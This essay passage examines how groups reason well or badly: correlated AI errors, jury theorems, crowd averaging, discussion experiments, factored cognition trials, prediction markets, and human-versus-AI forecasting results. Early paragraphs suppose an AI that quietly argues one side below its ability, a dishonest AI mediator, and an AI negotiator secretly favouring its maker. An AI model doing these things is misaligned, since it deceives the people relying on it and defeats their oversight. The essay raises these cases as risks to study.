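If twelve jurors ask the same model what a medical term means, they may all make the same mistake. Using different models would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors. A facilitator like the one in the hiring experiment carries less of this risk because it leaves people to supply the facts.

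AI can also persuade people of things that aren't true. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that slanted statements had caused the changes of opinion in their assembly and found none, but they had no reason to build a dishonest mediator, and other people might.

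Forethought suggests detecting the problem by swapping the names of two companies or parties in an otherwise identical question and checking whether the AI's answer changes. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views change after talking to a chatbot with how they changed in deliberative polls, where people discuss an issue after studying it. This comparison is a sensible warning system, but a chatbot could lie to people and still move their views in the same direction as a fair discussion would.

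Whether people lose skills by relying on AI depends partly on how the tool is designed. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems, but 17 per cent worse than other students in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. Deliberation tools could similarly ask people for reasons instead of supplying them. The trials so far are too short to show what skills a town council would lose after using such tools for ten years.

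A model may also help less than it seems to. Suppose a council asks a model for the best case for each side of an ethical dispute. If the model argued one side less well than it could have and did not say so, the council would have no sign that a better case was possible. Councillors might then dismiss a position that deserved consideration.

### How capable must the AI be?

Some of this work doesn't need a leading model. The Habermas Machine used a specially trained version of Chinchilla, a 2022 model, and some evidence suggested it outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model without special training. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* attributes most of the machine's success to its simulated election, which depends on a voting rule as well as a model.

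In the discussion of societal uplift, the post's author guessed that Claude 4, released in 2025, "might well be good enough" for tools that everyone would need. Harder work, such as helping governments negotiate or overseeing AI labs, might need stronger models, but far fewer people would need to use them. Another commenter was more hopeful about AI that could outnegotiate the best humans, though it might be hard to prove that such a system wasn't secretly favouring the company that made it.

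People who want both advanced AI and better collective reasoning can use the latest models without contradicting themselves. Doing so is more awkward for those who want to shift money away from the labs, because every subscription to a leading model helps pay for the next one. A halt that froze AI at its present level would still let its supporters use these tools. Aguirre's limit, roughly the best systems of March 2025, would be stricter. The hiring experiment used GPT-5, which came out later that year, and nobody has shown that an older model would have done as well.

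The answer also depends on whether anyone is working against the tool. A model that summarises village meetings well today will still do it well in ten years, because the task doesn't get harder as AI improves. But forged evidence will get harder to detect as forgers use better models, so defenders using old models would fall behind unless a halt also stopped the forgers from getting new ones.

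## When larger groups reason better, and when they stop

AI tools may help people pool what they know, but anyone who wants to expand collective reasoning institutions also needs to know what extra people and better rules can achieve. More funding can keep improving a group's judgement if its answers get better as it grows, but most of the extra money is wasted if they stop improving at a few dozen people. Mathematicians have worked out when larger groups give better answers and when they stop doing so, and experimenters have tested some of these results on real groups.

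### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is more than half, and voters make their mistakes independently, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. Larger groups do much better:

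| Voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 51% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 10,001 | under 0.1% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If each member of a group is right 60 per cent of the time, each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted towards the truth. A few tosses can easily come out wrong, but over thousands the share of correct votes settles near 60 per cent, which is enough for the right answer to win. Adding members makes the group less reliable when they are usually wrong. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of a hundred is much less likely to be correct than one member alone.

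Real voters' mistakes are usually correlated, even if they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and a way of thinking, and sit in the same hot or noisy room. If a witness lies convincingly, most of them will make the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence is sound in nine trials out of ten, and each juror is right 70 per cent of the time in those trials. In the tenth, the evidence is misleading and each juror is right only 30 per cent of the time. Overall, a single juror is right in 66 per cent of trials and a jury of 11 in 84 per cent. A very large jury gets almost every trial with sound evidence right and almost every trial with misleading evidence wrong, so no jury can be right in more than 90 per cent of trials. Past a certain size, better detective work would improve verdicts more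 than adding jurors would.

Condorcet's other assumption, that everyone is equally likely to be right, matters just as much. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. Without her, it would take about 40 people like the other two to match her accuracy. This favours small expert committees, if somebody can tell who the experts are. Often nobody can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group whose members are drawn at random doesn't get worse on average as it grows.

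### Averages and shared mistakes

When people estimate a number, they can average their guesses instead of voting. The error of the average then follows an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the guesses − spread of the guesses.

The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The average guess is 110, and the spread around it is 600. The squared error of the average guess is therefore 700 − 600 = 100, which is correct because 110 is off by 10.

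More varied guesses make a crowd wiser only when the variety doesn't come from worse guessing, though people sometimes take this identity to mean that variety always helps. If the third person had guessed 200, the spread would have risen to 2,600 and the average individual error to 3,500, leaving the group with a squared error of 900.

Adding people helps less when their errors are similar. Suppose that each person's error has variance s² and that any two people's errors have correlation r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. The variance of the average adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, then divides by n²:

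variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, only the second part shrinks toward zero. If r is 0.2, the variance can't fall below 0.2s², which is what five people with unconnected errors would achieve. The next table shows how many such people would give the same variance as a crowd.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
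| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, going from 100 people to 1,000 barely improves their average estimate, whereas cutting the correlation to 0.05 makes the original 100 equivalent to more than three times as many independent people as before. An institution with money to spare should therefore look for people with different sources and training before it adds more people. If everybody overestimates by the same amount, averaging won't remove that error.

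### Different people or better people

In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large group of problem-solvers picked at random will beat a group of the best ones. In their model, each solver starts from a proposed solution, improves it until stuck, and hands it on. The best solvers tend to get stuck in the same places, so a weaker solver who tries different things can sometimes improve a solution when they can't.

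The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem has very little content. Hong and Page assume that whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the population can improve on its answer. A large enough random group almost certainly includes all the people it needs, so it succeeds. The "best" group in the proof consists of copies of a single top solver, who sometimes gets stuck, and few employers face a choice between a group like that and a random one.

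Thompson's criticism of the theorem is convincing. A different approach may still make up for less skill, since people who think alike do get stuck in the same places, but only experiments can show how often it does.

### Following the crowd

Groups can also lose the benefit of their size because people watch one another. Suppose two restaurants stand side by side and each passer-by has a private hint about which is better, right two times in three. The first person follows her hint. The second sees where she went, but follows his own hint if it favors the other restaurant. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third should join them even if his own hint favors the other, because he has two hints against one. Everyone after him reasons the same way, so their hints never affect anybody else's choice.

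This is an *information cascade*. Each person in the queue acts reasonably, yet a queue of a thousand ends up at the worse restaurant one time in five, about as often as a majority vote among five people voting in secret. If all thousand had voted in secret, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

People also copy for less rational reasons. *A normative theory of luck*, which examines how popular options become more popular, distinguishes people who copy because they think others know more from people who copy because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with the majority. When people copy strongly for either reason, the worse option can become the more popular one. The usual remedy, which takes little effort, is for the chair to ask everyone to write down an opinion before anyone speaks.

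### Voting on reasons or verdicts

Even a group of careful, independent people can contradict itself. Suppose that a builder owes damages only if he had a valid contract and broke it, and three judges vote:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

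Each judge is consistent, but a majority finds that each condition holds, and a majority also finds that he owes nothing. Legal and political theorists call this the *discursive dilemma*. Adding judges wouldn't prevent it, so the court needs a rule for whether to count votes on the verdict or on the two conditions.

The voting rule can determine whether a larger group does better. Suppose the builder does owe damages, each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each question, and all mistakes are independent. Each judge then has a 36 per cent chance of getting both questions right and so reaching the right verdict. If 101 judges vote on the verdict, the majority will be right less than 1 per cent of the time. If they vote on each question separately and combine the results, they will be right about 96 per cent of the time.

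Voting directly on the verdict is sometimes better than voting on the questions. If the contract was valid but the builder kept to it, three judges reach the right verdict 85 per cent of the time by voting on the verdict, but only 77 per cent by voting on the questions. With 101 judges, voting on the verdict is almost always right, and voting on the questions is right about 98 per cent of the time. A large court can't know in advance which case it faces, so it is safer voting on the questions, which works well in both. Choosing the right rule can therefore matter more than adding judges.

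### When people talk

The formulas treat people as sources of votes or numbers, but people can also change one another's minds by giving reasons. The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could break it.

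David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 143 students and reported the results in 1998. Nine per cent of the students who worked alone got it right, compared with 15 of the 20 groups of five or six who discussed it (75 per cent). If groups succeeded only when they included someone who could have solved the puzzle alone, about 40 per cent would have got it right. Discussion must therefore have led some groups to an answer that none of their members would have found alone. But the puzzle's answer is obvious once somebody explains it, which is true of few public questions.

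When people share only their answers, the results are less encouraging. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone, answered every question five times and was paid for each good estimate. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates and some saw nothing.

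When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate. The right answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an official relying on that range would have been more likely to miss it. Even so, the students grew more confident. A committee whose members have converged can therefore look more trustworthy than it is. The effects were weaker on easier questions.

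Becker, Brackbill and other researchers found almost the opposite, that seeing others' estimates reliably made a group more accurate when nobody in the network had outsize influence. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) likewise identifies the main network property behind a crowd's accuracy as how far influence is concentrated in a few people.

A reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people may explain part of the conflict. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue that the effect of social influence depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. In the Zurich experiment, students guessed Switzerland's population density, and a few enormous guesses raised the average to 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. It then helps if some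 members become more influential than others, because most members guess fairly sensibly and their extra weight reduces the pull of the wild guesses. When first guesses are spread evenly around the truth, the plain average is already good and giving anyone extra influence makes it worse.

Almaatouq and colleagues assumed that talking concentrates influence and did not measure it in every group, so the explanation is uncertain. A simpler way to limit the effect of wild guesses is to use the median instead of the average. In Zurich, the median guess for density was 130, far closer to the true figure than the average of 2,644.

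### Many small debates

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the most useful experiment for anyone designing a large institution. At a public event, 5,180 people worked alone to answer eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

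The average of everyone's first guesses, made before any discussion, had 52 per cent less error than a typical individual's guess. But among the 1,400 people in five-person groups with complete answers, the average of just four groups' answers after discussion (20 people in total) had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses.

Averages improved by less than 3 per cent on the four questions that nobody discussed, so answering a second time was not the reason for the improvement. Discussion made answers within each group more alike, as it had in Zurich, but made the groups differ more from one another. Combining answers from separate groups therefore kept the variety that a single large conversation would have destroyed. The average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the entire hall's first guesses.

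When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. None of seven simple rules for combining the first guesses, such as following the most confident member, matched the accuracy of the groups' answers. However, these were general-knowledge questions that took a minute each, so the results are weak evidence about how groups would handle a budget or a treaty. In the original experiment, twenty people were enough to beat 1,400, which is encouraging about the value of organisation but gives no reason to recruit the other 1,380.

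Discussion can correct mistakes as well as spread them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model that argued opposite sides. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. The accuracy of panels, which combined several judges' answers by weighted voting, rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Most of the panels' gain probably came from the debate, since individuals improved nearly as much.

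Carro and colleagues also studied panels whose members deliberated. When members were alike, minorities who were initially right abandoned their answer more often than minorities who were initially wrong corrected theirs. In more diverse panels, the opposite happened. For panels of weaker AI models, no method of combining judgements significantly improved accuracy, even as the number of judges rose.

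Researchers disagree about how much a group's performance depends on its members' ability. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups have a general intelligence, and found it only weakly linked to members' IQ. But in 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported, from three studies of 312 people, that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If they are right, choosing able members would improve a group more than teaching its members to take turns. Neither team tested large groups, so their results don't show whether a group's ability keeps growing with its size.

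### The cost of keeping everyone informed

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five people form 10 pairs, twelve form 66 and a thousand form 499,500. If every pair needed to talk for five minutes a week, each person would spend 55 minutes a week talking in the group of twelve and 83 hours in the group of a thousand.

Large groups therefore have to leave out most of the links. A thousand people could send everything through one coordinator, which takes only 999 links but gives the coordinator a great deal of power. Or they could split into 200 groups of five, which takes 2,000 links in total, and then average the groups' answers, as Navajas and colleagues did.

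A group can reason better when its members communicate with fewer people. In a 2007 computer model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists choose between an old treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each tests whichever looks better so far and tells their contacts the results. If everyone hears every result, an unlucky early run can persuade them all to drop the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two others, some keep testing the new treatment for longer. These sparser networks were slower to reach agreement but more often agreed on the better treatment.

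Sarah Rosenstock and colleagues later showed that this advantage appears mainly when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, the trials are small and the treatments are almost equally good. With more scientists or larger trials, even a fully connected network usually got the answer right. Extra people help in this model as long as they keep running new tests instead of only repeating old conclusions. The model does not test whether larger teams do better science in practice.

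### Splitting a problem into small pieces

In the groups discussed so far, every member understood the question. *Factored cognition* instead breaks a hard problem into small pieces that people can solve without knowing what the whole is for, then combines their answers. If this worked in general, a big enough group could solve problems that no member could understand.

The nonprofit Ought studied this idea in the hope of training AI to reason in steps that people can follow. Its *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but can give tasks to 100 copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. The copies add 25 hours of work. If each of them has 100 copies too, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, and a third would add 250,000. The labour is almost unlimited, but nobody may spend more than 15 minutes learning about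 the problem.

Goldhaber and Evans describe an early trial that went badly in *Solving math problems by relay*. In late 2018, 103 programmers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new. In 48 hours of total work, they started 40 puzzles and solved four. One person working alone would have needed only 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. On one puzzle, a single faulty line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 people because nobody had time to understand the program well enough to find it.

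One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the full ten minutes reading them. Players made progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. They were new to this way of working, so better methods might have helped, and the trial had no proper comparison with people working alone. Still, it shows how quickly catching up can use up the extra labour.

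Ought (2020) then tried a more careful design on film reviews. An expert read a review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert backed the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each assessed single steps of the argument. The claim passed only if every step seemed sound.

In Ought's experiment with 49 claims, judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for combining judgements, accuracy was 65 per cent for one layer of argument and 69 per cent for two, a difference of two claims. Ought did not conclude that the second layer had helped. It also chose the settings after seeing the data, and other settings for the two-layer arguments gave between 55 and 67 per cent.

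The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The clues to their real age were too scattered through the review for a short quotation to include them all. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing, which is hard to do when you see only part of the argument.

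Larger arguments would also need each step to be judged more reliably. Judges who get each step right 90 per cent of the time would get every step right in 59 per cent of five-step arguments, but in only 12 per cent of 20-step arguments. If seven judges voted on each step and the majority decided, the figure for 20 steps would rise to 95 per cent. But that calculation assumes, as Condorcet did, that judges make mistakes independently, and the judges of the film reviews often missed the same gap.

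These trials used only a few dozen volunteers. They don't rule out factored cognition, because its supporters expected very hard problems to require far larger trees of tasks, with software to help split the work. A more basic doubt is whether thinking divides up so neatly. In an ordinary meeting, someone may sit silently for an hour and then say that she tried the proposed solution last week and it failed. If she had been given only a small piece of the problem, she wouldn't have known that her experience mattered.

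### A test of scale

None of these experiments tested whether a well-run group of 500 can do what a well-run group of 50 can't, which is the most important question for the proposal. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to groups of 5, 50 and 500 and giving them problems that are too hard for any one member but have answers that somebody can check. Some groups of each size would hold a single discussion, others would work in subgroups and combine their answers, and others would split the problem into pieces.

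The comparison must also account for the total hours worked. A group of 500 that spends two hours on a problem uses 1,000 hours, so the comparison should include a few able people who spend 1,000 hours between them. Otherwise the larger group might do better only because it worked longer. The researchers should also record each person's first answer, so they can tell whether a group stopped improving because its members made the same mistakes or because they couldn't keep one another informed.

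The problems Ought listed in its own trial suggest other precautions. Different people should choose the problems and prepare the arguments, every judge should read the same amount of text, and the researchers should decide how to combine answers before they see any results. They should also compare arguments of very different depths, such as one layer and five, because one and two may be too close to tell apart.

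Such a test would be possible but expensive. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 60 to 70 per cent, researchers would need roughly 350 attempts at each group size. If every group tried 20 problems, each size would require 18 groups, which means 9,000 people for the largest size alone, and somewhat more because one group's attempts aren't fully independent. If the success rate kept rising as groups grew from 5 to 50 to 500 people, with hours held equal, that would be a good reason to build larger institutions. If it levelled off at 50 people, the money would be better spent on many separate groups of that size, each working on a different problem.

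## Forecasting crowds and prediction markets

Nobody has run that experiment. But forecasting tournaments have compared ways of organising people on many questions whose answers later became known, and since 2024 some have also compared people's forecasts with those of AI.

### Scoring a forecast

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance and he wins, her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If he loses, her score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every score, so figures from different sources aren't always comparable.

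Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If she believes the chance is 70 per cent, reporting 70 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90 gives 0.25.

*Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, isn't enough for a good score. Suppose it rains on half the days of the year. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another answers 90 per cent on half the mornings and 10 per cent on the rest, and it rains on 90 per cent of the first group of days and 10 per cent of the second. She is also perfectly calibrated, but scores a better 0.09.

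Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so forecasters have to be compared with one another.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams.

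The training took about an hour and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to watch for common biases. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the gain from training at about 10 per cent over a year and the gain from teamwork at 23 per cent.

Each year the project also picked the most accurate 2 per cent, called them *superforecasters* and put them in teams together. About 70 per cent of them stayed in the top 2 per cent the following year, so luck explains only a small part of their success. Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 per cent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 per cent. The superforecasters gained a title, able colleagues and a reputation to defend at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each helped.

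The project averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and then pushed the average away from 50 per cent, a step called *extremising*. One version of this step squares the odds. A forecast of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Squaring the odds gives about 5.44, which is a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 84 per cent.

Extremising, or pushing the average forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent, makes sense because each person knows only part of the evidence. Suppose a question starts at even odds and two people each have one clue that justifies a forecast of 70 per cent. If they have the same clue, the right joint forecast is 70 per cent. If the clues are independent, combining them multiplies the odds and gives 84 per cent, but the plain average is still 70. Extremising therefore helps a group whose members know different things,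 but makes a group overconfident if its members all rely on the same information.

### How trades become a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 62 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 75 per cent expects to gain 13 cents per contract, so she buys, while a trader who thinks the chance is 50 per cent sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance.

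A prediction market's price is a rough probability, but it gives more weight to people who stake more money, whether or not they know more. Fees and the cost of tying up money for months also distort the price.

A market with few traders, known as a *thin* market, may offer nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson devised an automatic trader that always quotes a price. If q is the number of "yes" contracts it has sold minus the number of "no" contracts, then

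price = 1/(1 + e^(−q/b)),

where b depends on how much money the market's sponsor is willing to risk. If b is 100, a trader who wants to raise the price from 50 to 70 cents has to buy about 85 contracts for $51. If 50 cents was the right price, she can expect to lose about $9. The sponsor can never lose more than b × ln 2, or $69. Multiplying b by 100 multiplies all these sums by 100, so a sponsor can pay to make a price harder to distort. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest exchanges, mostly match traders with one another instead.

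### The record since 2024

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the exchanges with poll-based models. In the 2024 national presidential race, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every poll-based one. Kalshi also beat all the models in the state and Senate races.

Prediction markets scored better than the best-known models on the 2024 US presidential election, but hundreds of daily prices for one election are still close to a single test. The markets leaned towards Donald Trump while the models had the race about even, and Trump then won the election and all seven swing states. If Kamala Harris had won, the same prices would have scored worse than the models.

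The markets didn't outperform on every question, either. A trader who bet on the FiveThirtyEight model's forecast of which party would control the House would have made 32 cents per dollar staked against Kalshi and 40 cents against Polymarket. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts were less accurate because they ran for only six days with little trading.

Higher trading volume doesn't guarantee better prices. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that in 2024 Kalshi's markets pointed to the right outcome 78 per cent of the time and Polymarket's 67 per cent, although Polymarket had far more trading, at $2.4 billion. PredictIt, which limited how much each person could stake, was right more often than either, on much lower volume. But this measure is crude, because a market that correctly prices an event at 60 cents will point the wrong way 40 per cent of the time, and the exchanges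 didn't all list the same questions.

Larger samples are more reassuring. *The knowability of the future* covered about a million contracts on four platforms and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied, even when the outcome was still far off. The study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

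*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which analyses 353 million trades, finds that political prices stay too close to 50 per cent, while short-term weather prices are too far from it. A political contract priced at 70 cents therefore probably means that the event has a more than 70 per cent chance of happening. Extremising, which moves a forecast further from 50 per cent, corrects the same error in averages of people's forecasts.

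Superforecasters can still do better than a large market. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, compared its forecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races the day before the November 2026 elections. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the forecasters and 0.101 for the market, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The forecasters were more confident than the market of Democratic wins in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three. However, a national swing can move many races the same way, so these results are much weaker evidence than results from 16 independent races would be.

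### Manipulation and inside information

Press estimates put the two exchanges' combined trading in 2025 at roughly $40 billion, much of it on sport. Some of that trading does not reflect real disagreement. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years came from *wash trading*, in which people in effect trade with themselves to make the market look more active.

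Manipulators have also tried to move prices. Before the 2012 US presidential election, one trader on the exchange Intrade lost about $4 million to other traders on bets that, for weeks, made Mitt Romney look stronger than he did elsewhere. Manipulating the ruling on a contract's outcome can cost less than manipulating its price. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States paid out as if the two countries had signed one, although they hadn't, after a large holder of the token used to settle disputes voted for that outcome.

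Insiders are a harder problem, because their trades make prices more accurate. In January 2026 a new Polymarket account made about $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him. The next month, Israeli prosecutors charged two people with using military secrets to bet on the site. A government that wanted good forecasts might welcome such information, but it wouldn't want its enemies to learn of a coming attack from the price. And ordinary traders who keep losing to insiders will eventually leave, which makes the market thinner.

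### People against AI

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the most careful comparison of human and AI forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. It selected the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combined each group's forecasts (usually by taking the median) and compared the results.

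The Pros won by only 1.25 points per question. In the next tournament, their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to tell from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
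| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent when the Pros gave it 70 per cent. At the summer's score of −0.26, the bots' probability would be about a fifth of a percentage point below the Pros'.

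The teams may still differ in ability. In spring, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way, and Metaculus would have needed about 1,300 questions to cut it to one point. The best individual people also remain ahead of the best bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the contest, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

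A third comparison is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute estimated statistically how they would have done on later questions.

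Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that these people had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update as they go. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but randomised trials by its founders support its claim about the value of teams. It also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

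In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much forecasters improved on those prices. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, at least 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it by more than luck could explain after so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A high rank on these questions may therefore reflect little more than knowing to leave a good price unchanged. This weakens the evidence for AI but does little to strengthen the case for human forecasters.

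Metaculus's Pros answer new questions each season, so its results avoid the problem of an old human baseline. These results are the best reason to think that people and AI now forecast about equally well on questions that public evidence can settle within a few months.

### How the gap closed

The improvement comes partly from better models and partly from the software developers build around them. Metaculus runs some bots with a plain prompt and a news search. In every earlier tournament at least one of these bots reached the top ten, but in spring 2026 none did. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several searches at once, read screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question and combined the results of repeated attempts.

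*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at the investment firm Bridgewater. One part searches the news, another reconciles conflicting forecasts, and a statistical step corrects the models' systematic biases. Much of this resembles the Good Judgment Project, with software in place of volunteers.

The same limits apply to groups of AI models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that, on 113 questions, the best teams of models combine accurate forecasters that make different mistakes. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improves accuracy among different models but not among copies of the same model. Adding weak members makes a team perform worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten.

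De Neufville thinks AI's greatest advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. De Neufville used to think good forecasting depended on a feel for how things tend to go, but now suspects people often rely on judgement because they lack the time for a full analysis.

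### Do people and AI do better together?

A less accurate forecaster can still improve the forecasts of a more accurate one. Suppose a market puts every question at 50 per cent, while an overconfident AI answers 90 or 10 per cent. The events happen 60 per cent of the time when the AI answers 90, and 40 per cent when it answers 10. The AI's Brier score is 0.33, much worse than the market's 0.25. But moving the market's forecast a quarter of the way towards the AI's gives 60 or 40 per cent, which lowers the score to 0.24.

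Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. Let g be the existing forecast, f the AI's forecast and y the outcome. The best mixture is g + λ(f − g), with

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)]/E[(f − g)²],

where E means the average over many questions. The AI helps if its disagreement with the market tends to point away from the market's mistakes. If the two are unrelated, λ is zero and the AI adds nothing, however clever its reasoning looks.

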